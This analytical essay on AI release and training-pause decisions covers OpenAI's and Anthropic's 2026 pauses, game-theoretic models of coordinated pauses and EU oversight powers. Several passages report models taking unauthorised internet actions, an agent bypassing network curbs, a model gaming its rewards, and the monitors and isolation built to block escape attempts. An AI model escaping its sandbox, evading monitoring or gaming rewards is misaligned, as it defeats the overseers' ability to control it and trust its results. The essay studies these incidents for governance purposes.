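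OpenAI left details out of the public summary of its Safeguards Report because attackers could use them. This is a good reason not to publish a filter's weaknesses, but a company could disclose that it had rejected a partner-only release, and roughly why, without helping attackers much. GAO wants the Pentagon's analysts to give similar explanations in writing when they eliminate an alternative.

### Thresholds as gates or menus

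Companies can refuse to release any model that crosses a capability threshold. They can also treat crossing the threshold as a reason to look for safeguards that would make some form of release acceptable. The second approach gives managers several options, most of which involve releasing the model in some form.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has elements of both. A model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. That is a gate, though OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are suitable. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend other conditions for release or additional protections, and it should try to keep its recommendations targeted and no more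 disruptive than necessary. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical.

Anthropic used to have the strictest commitment, having promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled this back in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Under the new policy, it publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

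Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google can release the model only after an internal governance body has accepted that argument. Reviewers at both Google and OpenAI therefore have to judge whether the proposed safeguards are good enough, but they can do this conscientiously without asking whether a different form of release would be better.

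### The case for a firm gate

Considering more options could make companies less willing to refuse to release a model. In experiments Itamar Simonson published in 1989, products became more popular when they were a compromise between two more extreme ones. If directors have to choose between general release, restricted access and no release, restricted access may appeal to them as the moderate choice, even if the evidence shows that it is also too dangerous. If the model had to meet a fixed safety condition before any release, they would have decided how much danger was too much before anyone had a launch date to defend.

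Reviewing several plans also raises the chance of approving a dangerous one by mistake. Suppose that every form of release is too dangerous, and that reviewers wrongly approve a dangerous plan 10 percent of the time. If staff submit one plan, the chance of a wrongful release is 10 percent. If they submit four, and the reviewers' errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved rises to 34 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, because the plans all concern the same model and reviewers may judge them all correctly or all incorrectly. To keep the chance at 10 percent with independent errors, reviewers would have to wrongly approve fewer than 3 percent of dangerous plans. A company that adds intermediate options should therefore raise its standard of proof.

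A gate has a different weakness. If crossing a threshold means losing the product, the people who measure the model have a strong reason to conclude that it is just below the threshold. The evidence about Astra left some room for that conclusion. In OpenAI's laboratory, the model took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. But when Irregular, an outside security firm, tested Astra on 226 challenges, the model solved 86 and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited this result to argue that Astra was not yet Critical. The company may have found it easier to accept the label because it could still release the model.

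A fixed condition for release is also not binding if the company that set it can remove it. Anthropic dropped its pledge when competition made it harder to keep, which is also when a pledge is most needed. A company can get some of the benefits of both approaches by deciding before the tests which results would rule out every form of release, and comparing options only if the model passes. Refusal would then not be one of the options compared, though an outsider might still have to stop the company from changing the conditions later.

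### Releases that nobody can undo

The case for a gate is strongest when a company wants to publish a model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run a copy. OpenAI could tighten the limits on its Astra models because customers reach them through its own computers. It can also move a suspicious user to a stricter setting or close the account. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep using them, pass them on and train the model to ignore its safeguards. Altman gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in July 2025 to run more safety tests.

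A simple example shows the value of being able to withdraw access. Suppose a hosted model brings a benefit of 1 per quarter for eight quarters if nobody seriously misuses it, but there is a 10 percent chance that criminals will misuse it from the start, at a net loss of 5 per quarter. If the developer notices after one quarter and shuts the model down, the expected value of the hosted release is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 5, or 6.7. An open release might bring a benefit of 1.5 per quarter, since more people could adapt the model to their needs, but the misuse would continue for all eight quarters. Its expected value is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 40, or 6.8, which is nearly the same.

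If the chance of misuse is 20 percent instead, the hosted release is still worth 5.4, but the open release falls to 1.6. Being able to withdraw access therefore matters most when a company is unsure how dangerous its model is. It matters less if the company is slow to notice misuse. With a 10 percent chance of misuse and a year before anyone notices, the hosted release is worth 5.2. Withdrawing access can't undo an attack or delete an exploit that a criminal has saved.

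A company that starts with a hosted release keeps the option of publishing the weights later if all goes well, but it can't take back weights it has published. This is a good reason to try hosted access first, unless the benefits of openness are urgent or similar weights are already public, as they were by the end of GPT-2's staged release.

Developers can partly test an open release before they commit to it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes one method. Before OpenAI published its delayed model in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. Even then, it didn't reach OpenAI's High threshold. The test addresses the risk that critics of open weights worry about most, but attackers will have years to find better methods than the researchers had that summer.

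### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to overrule some developers' decisions to release AI models in the European Union. The AI Act lets it enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through an API or with deeper access that can include the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also require a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

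Fines for breaking these rules can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company that refuses to give it access for an evaluation or ignores a measure it has requested.

These powers let an outsider with different goals add an option. The voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model had no such outsider to add to the superintendent's proposal. If a developer has considered only general release and no release, for example, the Commission could ask it to limit a dangerous function to vetted users. The Act also provides for talks before the Commission imposes a measure, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the company offers in them. The talks could lead to a real search for alternatives, although the company would still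 know far more than the Commission about which ones are feasible.

The Commission's powers work best on hosted models. It can require a company to change what its servers do for European customers, and can check whether the company has complied. With open weights, it can make the company remove the files from its website, but copies would remain on other people's computers. A developer may also launch a model later in Europe or not at all, which protects the developer from the Commission, but someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack Europeans.

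## Decisions to pause AI training

A company that holds back a dangerous model may still be training a more dangerous one. Keeping a finished model inside the company requires no action, but training continues unless the company stops it, so a pause is an alternative to the status quo. Public debate has often treated a pause as one fixed proposal to accept or reject.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It argued that such systems could pose profound risks and that nobody was planning for them with enough care. It called for laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write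 shared safety rules, and for governments to impose a pause if the laboratories didn't stop quickly.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for less than the slogan "pause AI" suggests. Nine days after the letter, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not ask for a halt to all AI research or to the use of models already on the market. Even so, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, looked back on a global debate about the simpler question of "whether we should temporarily halt giant AI experiments".

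Presenting the pause as a yes-or-no question suited a campaign. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, and they would probably have found it harder to agree on a list of possible pauses. But people who wanted to stop releases instead of training, or who would support a pause only if Chinese companies joined it, had to oppose the letter or sign something they only partly agreed with.

The letter didn't produce a pause. Max Tegmark, who organised it and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". If he was right, considering more kinds of pause would have helped only if one of them addressed the competition between companies. The title of the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) indicates that the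 campaign had by then moved on to asking for regulation.

### The parts of a pause

A proposal to pause has at least five parts: which activity stops, for which models, who stops, for how long, and what ends the pause. The letter was fairly clear about the first four but vaguer about the last. It described what people should do during the six months but set no test for starting again.

Changing one part of a plan can produce a separate alternative. If a company learns that its model behaves dangerously only when it can reach the internet, it has a reason to stop training with internet access, but not to stop training without it. However, a five-month pause and a six-month pause are usually the same plan.

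Choosing which activity to pause matters most when people confuse stopping a release with stopping training. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Keeping a model inside the laboratory protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but does less about a model that breaks out during training. Anthropic said that keeping a system in-house doesn't remove the risks.

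A pause can end on a set date or when the company meets a condition. A date is easy to verify, but the problem may still be unsolved when it arrives. A condition fits the purpose better, but somebody has to judge whether the company has met it. If the company judges itself, it may decide too early that it has, because every week of waiting costs it money.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work several times in 2026, mostly after their own models took unauthorised actions on the internet during testing or training. Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. The practice tasks and the software around them are called environments.

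| Pause | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Better isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Over by 31 August | New safeguards, and rules for outside testers |
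| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A new monitoring system; manual review for some |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Announced 25 September, over by 1 October | Repairs after simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on security |

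OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that its summer pause consisted of several pauses. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then considered each remaining job separately. It delayed the largest run while staff used smaller ones to test the safeguards and the model's behaviour. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

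OpenAI restarted training with new monitoring, which it estimated used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use being monitored. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it restarted the largest one.

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some dangerous work and continued the rest, but only OpenAI made "a pause" its headline. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position that its most capable models didn't need one, provided that the safeguards in its 186-page risk report were followed. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

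Anthropic also restarted in stages. It resumed its own cybersecurity tests after building a system that blocks a model's escape attempts and alerts a person, and after moving high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers could resume if they followed new rules, such as checking before each evaluation that the model can't reach the internet. Most reinforcement learning was running again by the end of August, except in some environments that still needed a manual review and others that needed a better version of the monitoring system.

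Earlier in the year, Anthropic had paused without waiting for such an incident. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than its staff could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for faults, including tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, and returned each one to use only after repairing it. A review without a freeze might have found the same faults, but new ones would have kept arriving. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before going back. These criteria defined the end of the pause more clearly than those of most later pauses did, and most teams had met them by early summer.

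OpenAI's September pause had the widest scope. After stopping one training run on 20 September, the company decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model.) It is unclear whether "with tool-use" limits all three activities or only the last. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network controls and attack its own systems to look for more gaps. It would not resume training the model involved at all.

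OpenAI carried out those attacks with teams of AI agents, which found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the live internet. It made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. The 11-day figure in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* is the company's count from the day it stopped the first run. The wider pause, announced on 25 September, lasted about six days. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then trained its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI intended to continue doing so until it judged its safeguards adequate.

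The simulated attacks are good evidence that the pause improved security, because they exposed faults that OpenAI hadn't known about. They are weaker evidence that the pause ended at the right time, because OpenAI set the conditions, ran the tests and decided that it had passed. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations hadn't verified the repairs.

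Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, delayed pre-training of the company's next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company continued smaller-scale research, which would make up some of the lost time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei would extend the six-week delay if he wasn't satisfied with security by January.

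He also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company won't use the model for research on making its successors more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. This "pause" would let the company finish and study a model while delaying its use in building the next one. Asking whether to halt training doesn't bring this option to mind.

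### A game between two developers

None of these pauses required a competitor to pause too. A developer that stops alone may lose customers, staff and influence to one that continues, so the value of pausing depends partly on what others do, as a simple game shows.

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each continue or pause. If both continue, each gets a payoff of 1. If both pause, each gets 2, because they have time to make their models safer and neither falls behind. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 3.

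Each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. If B pauses, A gets 3 by continuing and 2 by pausing. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1, although each would get 2 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice, is for both to continue.

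A third option is to pause if the other developer verifiably pauses, and otherwise continue. If both developers choose this option, each might wait for the other forever, so we assume that they can stop together, for example on a date when inspectors visit both companies. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B continues | B pauses | B pauses if A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A continues | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
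| A pauses | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A pauses if B does | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If both choose the conditional pause, each gets 2. If A switched to continuing, B would continue too, and A would get only 1. If A switched to an unconditional pause, A would still get 2. The same is true for B, so both choosing the conditional pause is an equilibrium.

Mutual continuation is also still an equilibrium. If B continues regardless, A gets 1 by continuing or offering a conditional pause and 0 by pausing alone, so A has no reason to change. The new option therefore makes a joint pause possible but doesn't guarantee it. In this model, though, A loses nothing by making the offer and gains if B makes the same offer.

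The third option is live only if verification works. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a developer that secretly continues training, soon enough for the other to restart without loss. A cheat then expects q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, compared with 2 for keeping the agreement. Cheating is therefore the better choice if inspectors catch fewer than half of cheats. Even if they catch 80 percent, an honest developer takes some risk: it gets 2 when its rival is honest but expects only 0.8 when its rival cheats. The offer is then better than openly continuing only if the rival is honest with a probability above one in six.

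A pause is harder to agree on when more developers are involved. If each of five developers has a 90 percent chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that all five join is only 59 percent. A pause among four may still be worthwhile, but they would have to decide in advance how far ahead they would let the fifth get.

The basic game predicts that no company pauses alone, yet both companies did in 2026. Their payoffs probably differed from those in the game. A developer whose model breaks into other firms' computers faces lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. If these losses lower its payoff from continuing by more than 1, pausing is better whatever its rival does. The pauses were also short and partial, so the companies lost less by pausing than the table's payoff of 0 suggests. The game fits a long halt to a whole generation of models better than a two-week pause for repairs.

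### The argument over pacing

Anthropic similarly distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when they conflict, from pacing across the field, which is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Some of its leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter calling for more coordination. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for such coordination as soon as possible. The word "lawful" matters because competition law generally restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

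In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. These commitments did not include a pause, but evaluators with an employee's access could verify whether a company had stopped training, which a conditional pause requires.

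The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, resembled the game's unconditional pause. A company that pauses unconditionally earns 0 if its rival continues. Pausing only with a significant lead avoids that result, but two evenly matched companies with this rule would both continue, even if each would gladly have stopped with the other. A promise to stop if the rival verifiably stops would protect Anthropic from the same loss and still allow a joint pause.

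By November, both companies were asking for rules that would bind everyone. Business Standard reports that OpenAI had found its September pause hurt it competitively, and wanted common standards so that companies which took time over safety wouldn't lose out. Amodei argued that only legislation could ensure wide compliance. A law can change the payoffs even if the companies don't trust each other. If a company expects a penalty greater than 1 for ignoring a required pause, pausing is its better choice whatever its rival does.

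President Trump disagreed about the payoffs of a pause. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that he thinks fears about AI are overblown. If he is right, a joint pause would bring little benefit and might be worth less than continuing, so no verification scheme would make it attractive. He also said that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. An agreement among American companies would leave Chinese developers free to catch up, and inspecting those developers would be harder. But a developer with a large lead also loses less by pausing briefly, and Anthropic's policy treats a lead this way. Trump did agree with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, which could help the two countries verify a later agreement to pause, though it doesn't commit either country to make one.

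Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. He may have meant that each company can judge for itself when to stop. That is reasonable when a company bears most of the harm from its own mistakes, but less convincing when the harm falls on outsiders or when pausing would put the company behind its competitors.

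Listing more kinds of pause can't settle these disagreements, because someone who expects little danger and someone who expects a great deal could rank the same five options in opposite orders. A list would at least show whether they disagree about the danger, about verification or about a particular proposal.

### Halting before comparing

Requiring staff to compare alternatives before an urgent halt could do harm. The training run that OpenAI stopped on 20 September should have halted automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Business Standard reports that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. No rule about alternatives caused this delay, but requiring staff to write up two other responses first would have lengthened it.

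OpenAI already had a better kind of rule for its most serious alerts. Its systems page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to prove that the danger is real or that a pause is the best response. If the rule covered the September alert, the run should have stopped about two hours earlier.

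The case for halting training before comparing options depends on what each hour costs. Suppose an hour of lost training costs a company 1 unit and an hour of a real break-in costs 50. An immediate halt is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a 2 percent chance of being real. Managers can make the same comparison whether or not they halt the run, but at a 10 percent chance, three hours of comparing options costs an expected 15 units with the run still going and only 3 with it stopped.

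Pausing works well for training because a company can usually resume from a saved copy. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after it learned to game its rewards, and continued from a copy made before that. Pausing works less well when people depend on the system. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so an order to stop every model could also stop the ones providing that defence. Engineers need to decide beforehand which systems to keep running during a halt. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Throttling, or slowing a model down, could be an alternative to stopping it or leaving it running in an emergency, if engineers had tested it.

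Halting first also creates a new status quo, so those who want to continue the run have to make the case for it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would likewise require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But such a document, like the safety reviews before a release, can still lead to a whether-or-not decision. After the September halt, OpenAI could have resumed as before, resumed without internet access or abandoned the work. It resumed its frontier training without internet access and abandoned work on the model involved in the incident. Requiring a comparison of options would be most useful at this point, when the danger has stopped and the options differ in substance.

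The comparison needs a deadline, because people who want to restart will press for a quick decision, and those who fear the model may be content to let a temporary halt drag on. It also needs a limit on what counts as urgent. Halting first doesn't justify skipping the comparison for a six-month pause across the industry, because governments and companies would need weeks or months to arrange that anyway. They could use that time to compare a halt to all frontier training with narrower pauses and work out how inspectors would check each.
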